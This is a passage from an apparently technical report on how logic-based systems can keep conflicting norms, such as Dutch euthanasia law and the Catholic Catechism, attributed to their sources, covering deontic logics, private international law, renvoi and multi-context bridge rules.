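A user can answer "what if" questions by substituting values, without running the inference again. If the patient could no longer decide and had left a written declaration, $c$ becomes 0 and only $d\,n_2$ remains, so the Vatican still opposes the act and the WMA's declaration doesn't cover it. Setting $n_2$ to 0 shows what remains without the Vatican. If the store also has records from ten bishops' conferences that repeat the Catechism, substituting $n_2$ for each of them gives $11\,d\,n_2 + d\,c\,n_3$, which has twelve derivations but only two independent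 norms. A checker who finds a mistake by encoder B can also use the labels to find every conclusion that depends on B's work.

Labels can limit the damage from missing source tags, but the system then loses some correct conclusions too. Suppose an encoder enters N1 as the bare permission $P(a)$ and N2 as the bare prohibition $O(\neg a)$. De Kleer's system detects that $n_1$ and $n_2$ together imply a contradiction (given that the doctor met the criteria and reported the death), records the combination as a "nogood", and deletes every environment that contains it. The proof that every Dutch doctor must own a bicycle needs both norms, so it loses its only environment, while the permission and the prohibition each keep their own. But the conclusion that the Netherlands and the Vatican disagree about this doctor also needs both norms, so the system deletes that too. With source operators as well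 as labels, N1 and N2 don't contradict each other, so there is no nogood, and the disagreement remains as a conclusion with both records in its label.

With ten assumptions, a label can hold up to 252 environments, none of which contains another, and with twenty it can hold up to 184,756. Real stores should rarely come near that limit, since most legal conclusions follow in only a few ways. Rules that refer back to one another also cause trouble, because they may allow infinitely many derivations, which turns the polynomial into an infinite series.

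A label of this kind lists what the program used but not what had to be absent, which matters for any norm with an exception. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) attaches two sets of formulas to each line of a proof, those that must follow from the premises and those that must not. Its example is a rule that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin (small leather boxes containing scripture) unless it is night. "It is night" goes into the set of formulas that must not follow and stays there as the proof continues, so a checker can test the finished line in isolation. For N1, this set would include the doctor's failure to report. The sets don't identify who issued a rule, though an encoder could presumably add that.

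### One source's definition and another's prohibition

Suppose a nursing home's house rules forbid "euthanasia" on the premises but don't define it. The store contains three definitions, and they give different results.

| Definition | Injection for a competent adult who asks | Injection for a patient who can no longer decide but left a declaration | Withholding antibiotics so that death ends the suffering |
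|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch law (ending life on request) | covered | covered | not covered |
| Catechism | covered | covered | covered |
| WMA | covered | not covered | not covered |

A program with "says" has two premises relevant to whether the home forbids a doctor to withhold the antibiotics. The home says that euthanasia is forbidden, and the Vatican says that withholding them is euthanasia. These premises do not settle whether the home forbids the act, because the prohibition and the definition belong to different principals. That is accurate, since the home never adopted the Catechism's definition, but it leaves the doctor without an answer.

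If the program is allowed to combine the premises and keep their labels, it concludes that the act is forbidden and labels that conclusion with both the house rule and the Catechism's definition. Neither source alone supports the conclusion, so filing it under "nursing home" would misreport the home's position, and filing it under "Vatican" would present a house rule as Church teaching. The program should return the conditional conclusion that the house rule forbids the act if "euthanasia" has the Catechism's meaning. The managers can then say which meaning they intended.

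An untagged definition causes the worst outcome. An encoder might reasonably assume that a glossary is neutral and enter the Catechism's definition of "euthanasia" for the whole store. The program would then report that the WMA opposes ending the life of a patient who can no longer decide, although the WMA's own definition does not cover that patient. This report would be false even if every other norm in the store had the right source tag. A definition is a constitutive norm, so it has an issuer like any other norm and needs its own tag.

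Sharing facts seems safer. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) divide their knowledge base into "microtheories", sets of sentences that a program can reason from separately. Each person's norms have their own microtheory, and one microtheory can inherit everything in another. The running case could use the same arrangement, with the facts in a common microtheory and the Dutch, Catholic and WMA norms in separate ones that inherit from it.

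A problem arises when a source makes a factual claim that conflicts with the shared facts. Suppose a church's statement on euthanasia claims that legalisation always reduces trust in doctors, and the common store includes survey evidence that it sometimes doesn't. If every shared fact counts as something the church says, then the church says both that trust always falls and that it sometimes doesn't. By the first two rules for "says", the church then says everything, including that euthanasia is obligatory.

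In classical logic this happens even if the store has no survey. Suppose an axiom makes every truth count as something A says, and A has said $s$.

1. Either $s$ is true or $\neg s$ is true.
2. If $\neg s$ is true, A says $\neg s$ as well as $s$, and therefore says everything.
3. So either $s$ is true or A says everything.

No source could be mistaken about just one thing. Abadi later pointed out this problem, which is one reason logicians in this field prefer constructive logics, where "s or not s" needs its own proof. Facts such as the nursing home's antibiotics and the date of a death are usually safe to share between sources, but contested claims should stay attributed to whoever makes them.

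Garg's *Principal-Centric Reasoning in Constructive Authorization Logic* describes a logic that suits contested claims better. The logic is close to a constructive version of the modal logic S4. In Garg's logic, a plain fact doesn't automatically become something that a principal says, and hypothetical reasoning is relative to one principal's beliefs. Principals are also "conceited", which roughly means that each believes its own statements are true. So a program can work out what follows from the church's beliefs if the doctor withholds the antibiotics, without first settling whether the church is right about trust.

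Some facts also look more neutral than they are. For example, "The patient's suffering was unbearable" is a judgement, and the Dutch act requires the physician to be satisfied that it is true. The shared fact should be that the physician reached that conclusion, since a relative who disputes the judgement can still accept that the physician made it.

Norms themselves should pass between sources only where one source has adopted another's, as when a bishops' conference repeats the Catechism.

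### Tolerating conflict without naming sources

Many logicians have tried to make conflicting duties harmless without tagging them by source. A short derivation shows that giving up axiom D, the obvious first step, isn't enough.

1. $O(a)$ and $O(\neg a)$
2. $O(a \wedge \neg a)$, since two duties make a joint duty
3. $O(q)$ for any q, since q follows from $a \wedge \neg a$, and whatever follows from a duty is a duty

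Now everything is obligatory, which logicians call "deontic explosion". Robaldo and Pozzato (2024), in *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web*, take three requirements for a better logic from a survey by Lou Goble. The logic should treat a conflict of duties as consistent, avoid deontic explosion, and still allow arguments that seem plainly valid. John Horty gives the standard example of such an argument. Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative national service, and he ought not to fight. It seems to follow that he ought to perform the alternative service.

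Nuel Belnap's four-valued logic, from 1977, avoids explosion by changing what a truth value is. He imagined a computer that receives information from several people, and gave each sentence one of four values: told true, told false, told both, or told neither. With N1 read as a permission, "the doctor may end this life" gets the value "both", and nothing absurd follows. The value "neither" also usefully distinguishes a source's silence from a prohibition. But "both" doesn't record who said what, so the value is the same whether the Dutch legislature and the Vatican disagree or a town council has passed two incompatible bylaws. Belnap's logic also lacks the inference from "p or q" and "not p" to "q", which was the last step of the bicycle proof. Horty's argument about Smith needs the same form of inference, and Robaldo and Pozzato report that the argument is difficult to recover in logics without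 it.

Bas van Fraassen proposed a different approach in 1973, which Horty later reconstructed in default logic. Given a set of commands, something is obligatory if it follows from at least one subset whose commands can all be obeyed together and to which no other command can be added without creating a conflict. The hospital's order and the Vatican's ban each form such a subset, so $O(a)$ and $O(\neg a)$ both hold, but $O(a \wedge \neg a)$ doesn't. Smith's two commands can be obeyed together, so Smith has a duty to perform alternative service. In a more cautious version, something is obligatory only if it follows from every such subset. The doctor then has no duty either way, and the output no longer shows the disagreement.

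The bolder version tells the doctor "you must and you must not" without identifying the source of either command. A larger problem is that van Fraassen and Horty allow commands from different sources to combine. Suppose the hospital softens its order, so that a doctor must either carry out a qualifying request or refer the patient to a colleague. The Vatican forbids carrying it out. Together, these commands oblige the doctor to refer the patient. But the hospital would be equally satisfied if he performed the procedure, the Vatican would probably regard the referral as helping with a grave wrong, and the WMA opposes any duty to refer.

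A doctor committed to both the hospital's rules and the Catechism may still want this conclusion, because referral is the only option that breaks neither rule as stated. Smith could be in the same position if the duty to serve came from the state and the ban on fighting came from his church. Source operators block the inference. Van Fraassen and Horty's method allows it and presents the result as a plain duty. A program with labels can return "refer the patient" and show that this depends on the hospital's order and N2 together, so the doctor can see that neither source alone requires it.

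The freedom to choose among sets of commands also makes reasoning harder. Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that deciding whether a conclusion follows from at least one acceptable set of defaults is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP. By contrast, Michael Maher showed in 2001 that reasoning in propositional defeasible logic, from which LegalRuleML takes its three grades of strength, takes only time proportional to the size of the rule set.

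Robaldo and Pozzato want a program to report conflicts as well as keep reasoning when they occur. They distinguish a contradiction, which is illogical, from a conflict, which is merely unfortunate. If a building is on fire during a sandstorm, the people inside may have both a duty to leave and a duty to stay, and they must violate one. Robaldo and Pozzato define two deontic statements as conflicting if complying with one means violating, or not permitting, the other. Like Hill's account, this definition covers a clash between a permission and a prohibition, so their program would flag N1 and N2.

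The program stores its data in RDF, a web standard that breaks information into triples of subject, predicate and object, and draws conclusions with rules in SPARQL, RDF's query language. It detects a conflict when something permitted is a special case of something prohibited. A duty to pay £3 in cash conflicts with a ban on paying in cash, but a duty to pay £3 doesn't, since one can pay by card. In classical logic, p implies "p or q" for every q, and a rule that drew all those conclusions would fill the database with infinitely many triples. Robaldo and Pozzato leave the rule out for this practical reason, and the program avoids explosion partly because the bicycle proof needs that rule.

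Robaldo and Pozzato tested the program on worked examples, including Horty's argument and its variants, and published the code. They did not aim to make it efficient. The program also finds conflicts only for particular people, not between the rules themselves. Given a rule that everyone in the building must leave and a rule that everyone must stay, it finds a conflict for John only once someone has added John to the data. They suggest running the rules on invented people to find such cases.

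Every duty in Robaldo and Pozzato's system has a bearer, but no field identifies the issuer. This suits their purpose, which is to help legislators find and remove conflicts in their own statutes. The omission is a problem for N1 and N2, because nobody has the authority to remove that conflict, and a warning that doesn't identify the two sources can't show this. The issuer would be easy to add, because RDF allows statements about a triple. Robaldo and Pozzato mention a triple's author and date as examples, though they use the mechanism to mark triples as true or false.

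*A Realistic View on Normative Conflicts* reintroduces the sources of rules. It builds on three earlier many-valued logics of action, each of which settles every conflict in the same way. The "pessimistic" logic treats a conflicting option as forbidden, the "optimistic" one as obligatory, and the "neutral" one as neither. In the conflict between the hospital's order and the Vatican's ban, the pessimistic logic gives the Vatican's answer and the optimistic logic gives the hospital's, although neither represents where a rule comes from. The "realistic" alternative leaves a conflict unsolved unless it comes from sources that can be compared, so the doctor's conflict stays open until somebody ranks the hospital against the Vatican.

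### Conflicts inside one source

Even with sources kept apart, it can be unclear what a single source now requires if it has changed its rules or added exceptions. The 2024 calculus by Olson and colleagues is meant for this case. They left the merging of norms across individuals and institutions for later work.

The calculus separates what a person has said from what she presumably believes. Duties extend to more general behaviour, so someone who says that you must wear a helmet on a bicycle presumably thinks you must wear head protection. Prohibitions extend to more specific behaviour, so someone who says "do not cook" presumably objects to your cooking vegetables. The calculus withdraws such an inference when a conflicting statement blocks its path.

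Under the upward and downward rules, some apparent conflicts are not real ones. "You must cook on Monday" and "you cannot cook vegetables in the morning" are compatible, because you can cook something else. Lawyers would say that the more specific rule prevails, a principle Olson and colleagues call a "red herring" because the rule about vegetables is just an additional rule. When two statements do conflict, the later one takes precedence. Olson and colleagues prove twelve theorems to this effect for different combinations of norms and report no experiment.

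In the calculus, a later general prohibition completely defeats an earlier specific permission. If your sister says that you may help her cook and later says "no cooking", she has probably changed her mind, so this result fits. But if the Dutch parliament passed a general ban on giving anyone a lethal dose of a drug, the calculus would cancel the earlier exception for euthanasia by injection, whereas lawyers have a maxim that a later general law does not repeal an earlier special one. So the right method depends on the kind of source, even when all the rules come from a single source.

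The upward rule is controversial. Robaldo and Liga discuss an objection about penalties in *On the interplay between entailments among obligations and their violations*. If a duty to consult an independent physician also creates a duty to consult some physician, a doctor who consults nobody has violated two duties, and it would be odd to fine him twice.

The 2026 system drops the upward rule and uses norms to check a program's plans. Before acting, the program checks whether the relevant person believes the act is permissible. Under "prohibitive closure", an act is forbidden unless that person has permitted it and no prohibition defeats the permission. A later prohibition that covers everything in the permission defeats it completely. A prohibition that covers only part of the permission defeats that part, regardless of which came first. Under "permissive closure", whatever the person hasn't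 forbidden is allowed.

Olson and colleagues built this into SocialBot, a chatbot that learns what its users like and whom they allow it to tell. They tested it on 1,536 synthetic dialogues, intended to cover every combination of conflict, preference and question in this narrow domain. In one, a user called Plato says he likes juice and soda. He tells the bot not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then says it may share his juice preferences. Socrates asks what Plato likes. Both norms apply to telling Socrates about juice, but the prohibition takes precedence, and the correct reply is "I can't say".

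SocialBot gave the correct reply in all 1,536 dialogues. Olson and colleagues compare this with guessing among five possible replies, a weak baseline for a program that follows explicit rules. They also wrote the correct replies themselves, so the test shows that the software, including its translation from English into logic, works as they intended, but not that the calculus correctly represents what people mean. A real Plato who added the sentence about juice might well have wanted Socrates to hear about it. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single action on synthetic data, and that the method assumes background knowledge of which behaviours fall under which.

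All users share that background knowledge, so the problem of untagged definitions returns to a small extent. If the common ontology counts prescriptions as medical records, a ban on sharing medical records covers prescriptions, even for a user who considers them separate.

Closure rules, which treat a source's silence as a ban or a permission, can make a store misreport its sources. Treating silence as a refusal is sensible for a chatbot with private information. But the WMA says nothing about N4's lay counsellor, so the store would falsely report a WMA ban under prohibitive closure or a WMA permission under permissive closure. A designer who wants a safe default should store it as their own norm, with their own tag.

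SocialBot never has to compare two people's norms, because it checks only those of the person whose preference it is about to reveal. In effect, each user controls her own information. A medical version would soon need more than this. If Karli lets the bot share her genetic test result, and it also reveals her sister's risk of the same disease, the bot would check Karli's norms but not her sister's.

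## How one system of rules refers to another

Keeping each source's norms apart isn't enough, because some sources refer to each other, as national legal systems often do. For example, an Italian rule may require an Italian judge to decide a contract dispute by English law. Such rules belong to private international law, also called conflict of laws. It covers jurisdiction (whose courts hear a case) and choice of law (whose rules those courts apply).

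Within one legal system, lawyers usually rank conflicting rules, for example by putting a higher authority above a lower one or a later rule above an earlier one. States treat each other's legal systems as equals, so Italian and English law have no such ranking. Private international law instead assigns each case to one system. A judge in Bologna who applies an English rule doesn't declare the Italian rule false, and she may apply the Italian rule in her next case. The two countries' rules still conflict, but only one of them decides each case.

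Courts can refuse to apply a foreign rule that violates their own country's fundamental values. For example, a country that allows only monogamy may decline to recognise a polygamous marriage from abroad. Courts also generally apply only their own country's criminal law, so a French court that tried a doctor for ending a life would use the French penal code, not N1.

### A software contract in Bologna

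*The Modular Logic of Private International Law* (Dung and Sartor, 2011) extends a model the two first published in 2010. It gives each legal system five modules: overall procedure, jurisdiction, which domestic court is competent, choice of law, and substantive law. The facts of a case have their own module. While working in one module, the program can "call" another to check whether a particular conclusion holds there. It brings back only the answer, so the two sets of rules never mix.

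In the worked example, a British software firm, Jones, sues its Italian customer, Rossi, in the tribunal of Bologna. Rossi has broken their contract, which fixes the compensation at 20,000 euros. This amount is unfairly high, and the judge could reduce it under Italian law. The contract doesn't specify which law governs it. The program makes four calls.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
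| Do Italian courts have jurisdiction? | yes | Rossi has its domicile in Italy |
| Is this the competent Italian court? | yes | Bologna covers Rossi's domicile |
| Which country's law applies? | the UK's | Jones supplies the software and has its main place of business there |
| What does that law require? | Rossi pays 20,000 euros | the contract fixes the sum |

The third answer takes the most work. For contracts, the Italian choice-of-law module calls the Rome Convention, a European treaty that an EU regulation has since replaced. Under the convention, the parties may choose the law. If they don't, the court applies the law of the country most closely connected with the contract. The court presumes this is the country of the party providing the "characteristic performance", which here is the software.

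Inside each module the program reasons with arguments that may rest on assumptions. One of them here is that the parties chose no law. An assumption stands until another argument establishes the contrary, as a clause choosing Italian law would have done. The judge could then have reduced the sum. The case module records that 20,000 euros is unfairly high, but the British module has no rule that uses this fact. (The encoding is simpler than the real law, since English courts refuse to enforce a clause that amounts to a penalty.)

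Courts have disagreed about how easily the presumption can be set aside. In a 1992 case a Dutch company sold a paper press to a French one, and the Dutch court applied Dutch law although everything except the seller's location pointed to France. English courts gave the presumption less weight. One applied German law to a contract between a German concert organiser and the English band Oasis, although the presumption pointed to English law because the band was the performing party. In 2009 the European Court of Justice adopted the weaker presumption. Dung and Sartor put the two readings in separate modules, and the program returns the answer under each. They call this "credulous" reasoning, in which a conclusion counts if at least one defensible set of arguments supports it.

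Credulous calls can combine answers that no single reading supports. In an abstract example from Dung and Sartor, a module supports p on one reading and q on another, but never both together. A rule elsewhere requires both, and the program applies it because separate calls for p and q each return yes. With N1, a hospital's program could call the Dutch module once to check whether euthanasia is permitted and again to check whether it is an unpunished offence. It would get yes both times, although these are rival readings of one statute. Both answers would be correctly tagged "Dutch law", so the tag wouldn't reveal the mistake. Each answer should also carry a label for the reading it depends on.

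### Two courts for one defendant

*Arg-tuProlog* (Calegari, Contissa and colleagues, 2020) presents working software for this kind of modular reasoning. In its example, someone brings a claim against Marius, an Italian who lives in Rome. One module contains part of the Brussels Regulation, the EU's rules on jurisdiction, and it calls an Italian module and a Bulgarian one. In the first version of the case, Marius also has his business in Rome, and the program returns the court of Rome under article 3.1 of the Italian statute.

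In the second version, the defendant's principal place of business is in Sofia. The Bulgarian statute gives Bulgarian courts jurisdiction over such a defendant, so the program returns both Rome and Sofia, each with its country and article. It reports the conflict without resolving it, as a tagged store should. This works because the country and article are part of the query itself, so a programmer can't drop them by copying only the conclusion.

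Calegari and colleagues call the result an inconsistency, which seems too strong because two courts can both be entitled to hear a case. Dung and Sartor note that the older Brussels Convention often lets the claimant choose. A problem arises only if both courts proceed. The example also simplifies the regulation, which mostly excludes national jurisdiction rules when the defendant lives in an EU country. A lawyer would first check whether the regulation's own rules allow a claim in Sofia.

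### Renvoi

Choice-of-law rules are part of a country's law, so a reference to French law may include a reference to the French choice-of-law rules. Lawyers call it renvoi when those rules refer back to the country where the case began. Markovich describes a true case in *On the Formal Structure of Rules in Conflict of Laws*. Sándor Farkas left his house in the Hungarian countryside, moved to France, lived with a Frenchwoman for decades and exchanged his Hungarian citizenship for French. After he died, his siblings in Hungary applied for the house.

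The Hungarian notary had to decide whose inheritance law to use.

1. Under the Hungarian rule, the personal law of the deceased governs inheritance. Farkas was French, so French law applies.
2. French law has the same general rule, but with an exception for real estate, which follows the law of the place where it stands. The house is in Hungary, so Hungarian law applies.
3. Hungarian law includes the rule in step 1.

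A program that followed these references literally would never finish. Markovich analyses the problem in input/output logic, where an ordinary norm pairs a condition with a requirement. A choice-of-law rule instead pairs a whole area of cases with a whole legal system:

$$(A, N^{FRA})$$

The loop arises because $N^{FRA}$ contains the French choice-of-law rules, $N^{FRA}_{CoL}$. Hungary's decree removed them:

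$$(A, N^{FRA} \setminus N^{FRA}_{CoL})$$

Under this rule alone, the notary would stop after step 1 and use French inheritance law. But the decree added that if the foreign law refers back to Hungarian law, Hungarian law applies. So she checked the French choice-of-law rules, found that they referred back to Hungarian law, and used Hungarian inheritance law.

Some other countries allow no onward reference to a third country, and some allow a limited number of steps. According to Dung and Sartor, an Italian judge follows a reference to a third country only if that country's law doesn't refer the case on again. Their program avoids loops by ranking the modules and allowing each to call only modules of lower rank. This suits contracts, because the Rome Convention excludes renvoi, but it can't represent the Farkas case, where each country's choice-of-law module has to call the other's.

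Markovich wonders what would have happened if the girlfriend had started the proceedings in France. If the French court also accepted a reference back to its own law, it would go from French law to Hungarian law because of the house, then back to French law because of his citizenship. Each court would then apply its own country's inheritance law, and the outcome would depend on who filed first and where, even though neither country's law is false or ranks above the other.

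An EU regulation now prevents this by giving the two countries the same rule. For deaths since August 2015, the law of the country where the deceased habitually lived normally governs the whole estate, including houses abroad.

### Several institutions over one agent

Private international law selects one system per case, but a person is often subject to several at once, like a Catholic doctor in a Dutch hospital. Li (2014), in *Normative Conflict Detection and Resolution in Cooperating Institutions*, studies this situation for software agents. In Li's work, an "institution" is a set of norms with its own purpose, such as a statute or a company's policy. One example is a foreign student in Britain after the government reduced permitted working hours in 2011. The visa rules limit how many hours the student can work, while the university's studentship might require a minimum number of teaching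 hours.

Li distinguishes three ways to combine institutions:

- Coordinated institutions respond to the same events but never affect each other.
- Interacting institutions stay separate, but a "bridge institution" contains rules by which an event in one changes what holds in another.
- Merged institutions become a single new one, as when two companies merge.

Merging loses the source tags unless the designer deliberately keeps them. Coordinated institutions are closer to the Catholic doctor's situation than to private international law, which is Li's comparison, because every institution applies at the same time.

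An encoder writes each institution in InstAL, a language for describing how events create and end permissions, powers and obligations. Software translates this into answer set programming, in which a solver finds every collection of facts that satisfies a set of rules and constraints. Each collection, or answer set, is one possible history of events and their consequences. Li adds a constraint that discards any history without a conflict. If the solver finds nothing, the institutions are free of conflict for every sequence of events up to the length tested, though longer sequences might still produce a conflict.

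The program checks for two kinds of conflict. In a weak conflict, something such as a permission holds in one institution but not in another, and the agent can avoid a violation by not acting. In a strong conflict, one institution requires an act that another doesn't permit, so the agent must break the rules of one of them.

Li's case study has three institutions called Castle, Lord and Realm. Castle obliges every male over sixteen to serve in the army, while Lord and Realm exempt anyone who is an only son. Tom, who is an only son, and Bob, who is not, both register. For Tom, the program reports both a weak and a strong conflict between Castle and each of the other two institutions. It reports no conflict for Bob. It also finds a weak conflict between Realm and Lord, because the king has called on the western castle to fight while the lord permits only castles under attack to fight.

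The strong conflicts depend on a questionable encoding. When Lord and Realm exempt Tom, the encoded rule ends both his duty and his permission to serve. Li has no separate operator for prohibition and represents it as the absence of permission, so the exempted Tom is forbidden to enlist. A real exemption would normally leave him free to volunteer, and he could then satisfy all three institutions by serving.

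Li's method handles one kind of silence well, because the program reports a conflict over a permission only if both institutions have that permission in their vocabulary. The WMA has nothing on N4's lay counsellor, so the program would find no conflict between the WMA and N4. However, the method requires all institutions to use the same term for the same thing, which hides any difference between their definitions of euthanasia.

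Once the program has found a conflict, it can propose a repair. Li ranks the institutions, and the program changes only the lower-ranked one's rules. The conflict becomes a negative example for inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules to fit given examples. The program generates possible changes, keeps those that remove the conflict, and selects the one with the fewest added or deleted conditions. If Castle ranks lowest, giving it the same exemption for only sons would remove the conflicts over Tom. Some conflicts depend on one another, since an institution can't be the fixed standard for one repair while another repair is changing it. The program resolves these over several rounds.

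Minimal revision is useful to a body that can amend the lower-ranked rule, such as a ministry whose regulations clash with a statute. It would be a serious mistake in a store of N1 and N2. If Dutch law ranked higher, the program would find the smallest edit to paragraph 2277 of the Catechism that lets the doctor proceed, and the store would then report an exception that the Vatican never made. Any such output needs its own tag marking it as a program's proposal to the Vatican.

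Li's main example of interacting institutions is Facebook's Irish subsidiary. EU privacy law allowed it to send personal data to another country only with adequate protection, while American surveillance law required American companies to cooperate with data collection. The EU had decided that American companies counted as providing adequate protection if they signed up to a set of principles called Safe Harbour, and this decision was in effect a bridge between the two systems. In 2015, in a case that began with a complaint about Facebook Ireland, the European Court of Justice struck the decision down. In practice, this resolved part of the conflict without revising either body of law, and companies had to find another legal basis for their transfers.

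### Rules about making rules

Some institutions regulate the content of other institutions' rules. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, distinguishes two constraints on anyone who makes rules. One concerns what the rules should contain, as when a human rights charter limits what a parliament may enact. The other concerns how the rule-maker can change them at all. King's framework, PARAGon, represents both with "counts-as" rules of the form "A counts as B in context C", which come from the philosopher John Searle. (In this report's terms they are constitutive norms.)

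King's case study on content has three levels: national regulations on keeping communications data, the EU directive behind them, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The charter protects private life, which is much more abstract than a duty to store phone records, so a program can find a violation only if it has a rule that storing the records counts as interfering with private life. The European Court of Justice annulled the directive in 2014 because it interfered too much with private life and data protection. When PARAGon finds a lower-level rule that doesn't comply, it looks for the smallest change that would fix the rule, much as Li's program does.

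In 2022 the European Court of Human Rights examined Belgium's euthanasia act under the right to life. It accepted the act's conditions for euthanasia but found a violation in how Belgium had reviewed one woman's death afterwards. The bearer of the European norm is the Belgian state, not doctors. An encoder who filed it beside N1 as another rule for doctors would misstate who has to comply.

Rules about how to change rules apply to N4. Under the Dutch constitution, a bill becomes law only after both chambers have passed it and the government has ratified it. If the store included that rule, a program could derive N4's status from recorded votes instead of waiting for an encoder to update the field. King points out that this gets complicated because a change to the rules can affect which later changes are valid.

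No institution stands above both N1 and N2 in this way. The Netherlands accepts the European Convention on Human Rights, but the Vatican isn't a party to it. The Vatican claims that a higher moral law limits every parliament. In the encyclical *Evangelium Vitae* (1995), Pope John Paul II wrote that laws authorising euthanasia are "completely lacking in authentic juridical validity". That claim has no effect in Dutch law. The status field therefore needs a source tag too, because N1 is in force under Dutch law but isn't valid law according to the Vatican.

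### Bridge rules in general

Legal modules and interacting institutions are special cases of a more general structure, the multi-context system. *Equilibria in Heterogeneous Nonmonotonic Multi-Context Systems* (Brewka and Eiter, 2007) defines it so that each source can have its own kind of logic. Dutch law could use defeasible rules with exceptions, while the Catechism's ban could use classical logic.

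A context has three parts: a logic, a knowledge base $kb_i$ written in that logic, and a set of bridge rules. A bridge rule adds a sentence to its own context when certain sentences hold, or fail to hold, in others. A hospital that forbids whatever the WMA opposes would have this one:

$$\text{hospital}: O(\neg a) \;\leftarrow\; (\text{WMA}: \text{opposed}(a))$$

A state of the whole system, S, assigns a set of beliefs $S_i$ to each context. It is an equilibrium if every context accepts its own beliefs after taking in what its bridge rules deliver:

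$$S_i \in ACC_i(kb_i \cup \{\text{conclusions of } i\text{'s bridge rules that apply in } S\})$$

Here $ACC_i$ gives the belief sets that context i's logic accepts for a given knowledge base.

Renvoi can have more than one equilibrium. Suppose each court's only rule for the house is to apply whatever law the other court would apply. It is then an equilibrium for both to apply Hungarian law, for both to apply French law, or for neither to have an answer, since in each case each court is doing what the other does. A program that follows references step by step runs forever, while one that searches for equilibria finds several and has no way to choose among them. Both programs need Hungary's stopping rule, or something like it.

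A system can also have no equilibrium, even if every source is consistent. Suppose a clinic offers euthanasia exactly when the nearby hospital doesn't, and the hospital offers it exactly when the clinic does. If the clinic offers it, the hospital does too, and then the clinic doesn't. If the clinic doesn't, neither does the hospital, and then the clinic does. *Preferential Multi-Context Systems* (2015) describes a method of "diagnosis" that restores an equilibrium by finding bridge rules to switch off or make unconditional. In this example, four single changes would work, since either rule could be switched off or made unconditional.

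| Repair | Who offers euthanasia |
|---|---|
| Switch off the clinic's rule | neither |
| Switch off the hospital's rule | the clinic |
| Make the clinic's rule unconditional | both |
| Make the hospital's rule unconditional | the hospital |

Every possible outcome is on the list, so consistency alone isn't enough to choose one. For a tagged store, diagnosis has an advantage over Li's revision because it changes only the links and leaves each source's knowledge base unchanged. The store should still record who chose the repair.

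Bridge rules can also lose provenance. When the hospital's rule applies, it adds $O(\neg a)$ to the hospital's knowledge base as the hospital's own norm. The hospital did adopt the norm, but the link to the WMA is lost unless the program also records which bridge rule added it. A checker would need that link to find the affected norms if the WMA later changed its policy. Ordinary bridge rules can only add information, as *On Minimal Change in Evolving Multi-Context Systems (Preliminary Report)* (2015) explains. "Managed" systems allow other operations, such as deleting the hospital's old policy when it adopts a new one.

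### Canon 22 and conscience clauses

Most of these models concern law, so it is a fair question whether they also suit religion and morality. Canon 22 of the Catholic Church's Code of Canon Law (1983) is almost a bridge rule already. Where canon law defers to civil law on some matter, the civil law has the same effects in canon law, provided it isn't contrary to divine law and canon law doesn't provide otherwise. In the notation above, for a civil rule s:

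$$\text{canon law}: s \leftarrow (\text{civil law}: s),\ \text{deferred}(s),\ \text{not contrary to divine law}(s),\ \text{not otherwise provided}(s)$$

Other canons specify the matters on which civil law applies. Canon 1290 incorporates the local civil law of contracts, and canon 110 treats children adopted under civil law as the children of their adoptive parents. So if a Dutch parish buys a building, Dutch contract law also binds it under canon law. Canon law doesn't incorporate N1, because it doesn't defer to civil law on killing and the Church considers euthanasia contrary to divine law. The condition about divine law resembles a court's refusal to apply foreign rules that violate its own country's values. In both cases, the receiving system's own standards determine what is excluded.

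Civil law can also refer to religious law. Dung and Sartor mention that a Catholic marriage in Italy has the same legal effects as a civil one, but church courts apply canon law to decide whether it is valid. Those courts may find it invalid because one spouse lied about not wanting children, while Italian civil law would judge the case differently.

But canon law is a legal system with courts and a legislator, so these examples show only that the model extends to religious *law*. N2 comes from the Catechism, which is moral teaching but also has something like a bridge rule. Paragraph 2240 makes paying taxes a moral obligation, and the state sets the amount. Paragraph 2242 requires citizens to disobey civil authorities whose orders are contrary to the moral order. Judaism has a comparable principle, "the law of the kingdom is the law", which rabbis apply mainly to property and money, not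 to ritual prohibitions. A moral tradition can therefore adopt parts of the law and set limits on what it adopts.

Statutes seldom refer to a moral tradition by name. More often, they have a conscience clause, which exempts people whose convictions forbid them to take part in something. Under section 4 of Britain's Abortion Act 1967, nobody has a duty to participate in an abortion to which they have a conscientious objection, except where the treatment is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. The exemption depends on the individual's belief, so a bridge rule encoded as "exempt if the person's church forbids it" would wrongly exempt a Catholic nurse who has no objection and deny the exemption to an atheist who does.

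The statute also determines which tasks the exemption covers, although a person's conscience determines whether they have an objection. Two Catholic midwives in Glasgow, who coordinated work on a labour ward, objected to supervising and supporting staff who carried out abortions. Their view of complicity was wider than the law's, and in 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled against them because "participate" in the statute meant taking part in a hands-on way.

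### When neither tradition refers to the other

Suppose a utilitarian agrees with Peter Singer about euthanasia and a Catholic accepts N2. Neither tradition has a rule that refers the question to the other. Markovich suggests that the techniques of private international law could help the Jiminy advisor, whose stakeholders may follow different moral rules, but several things those techniques rely on are missing in this case.

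A connecting factor is the feature of a case that ties it to a particular system, such as a house's location or a dead man's citizenship. A designer could propose the patient's own tradition as the connecting factor, so that N2 governs Catholic patients and Singer's view governs utilitarian ones. Private international law offers a precedent, since Farkas's citizenship decided his personal law. But the Vatican addresses N2 to every doctor, whoever the patient is, and a utilitarian doesn't think that suffering matters less in a Catholic. Both would regard assigning rules by the patient's tradition as a mistake about morality. A state, by contrast, can accept a limit on where its contract law applies without changing what that law requires.

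The traditions also don't recognize each other's authority the way states do. France accepts that Hungary has authority over some matters, but the Vatican may respect utilitarians as people without accepting that utilitarianism has authority over any question.

Finally, a program that serves both a Catholic and a utilitarian has no court, and no home system of rules except what its designer built in. The Hungarian notary had one, and applied Hungarian choice-of-law rules because she was a Hungarian official. If the designer adds the rule "follow the patient's tradition", the program will stop looping and give an answer, but that rule comes from neither tradition and needs the designer's own tag.

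## Choosing one action when the sources disagree

The store can hold both N1 and N2 indefinitely, but a doctor either gives the injection or doesn't, and a program that controls the hospital's drug cabinet either releases the drug or keeps it locked. To choose one action, somebody has to supply a priority rule, which determines which of two conflicting norms prevails, or find a substitute for one.

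### Priority rules in law and software

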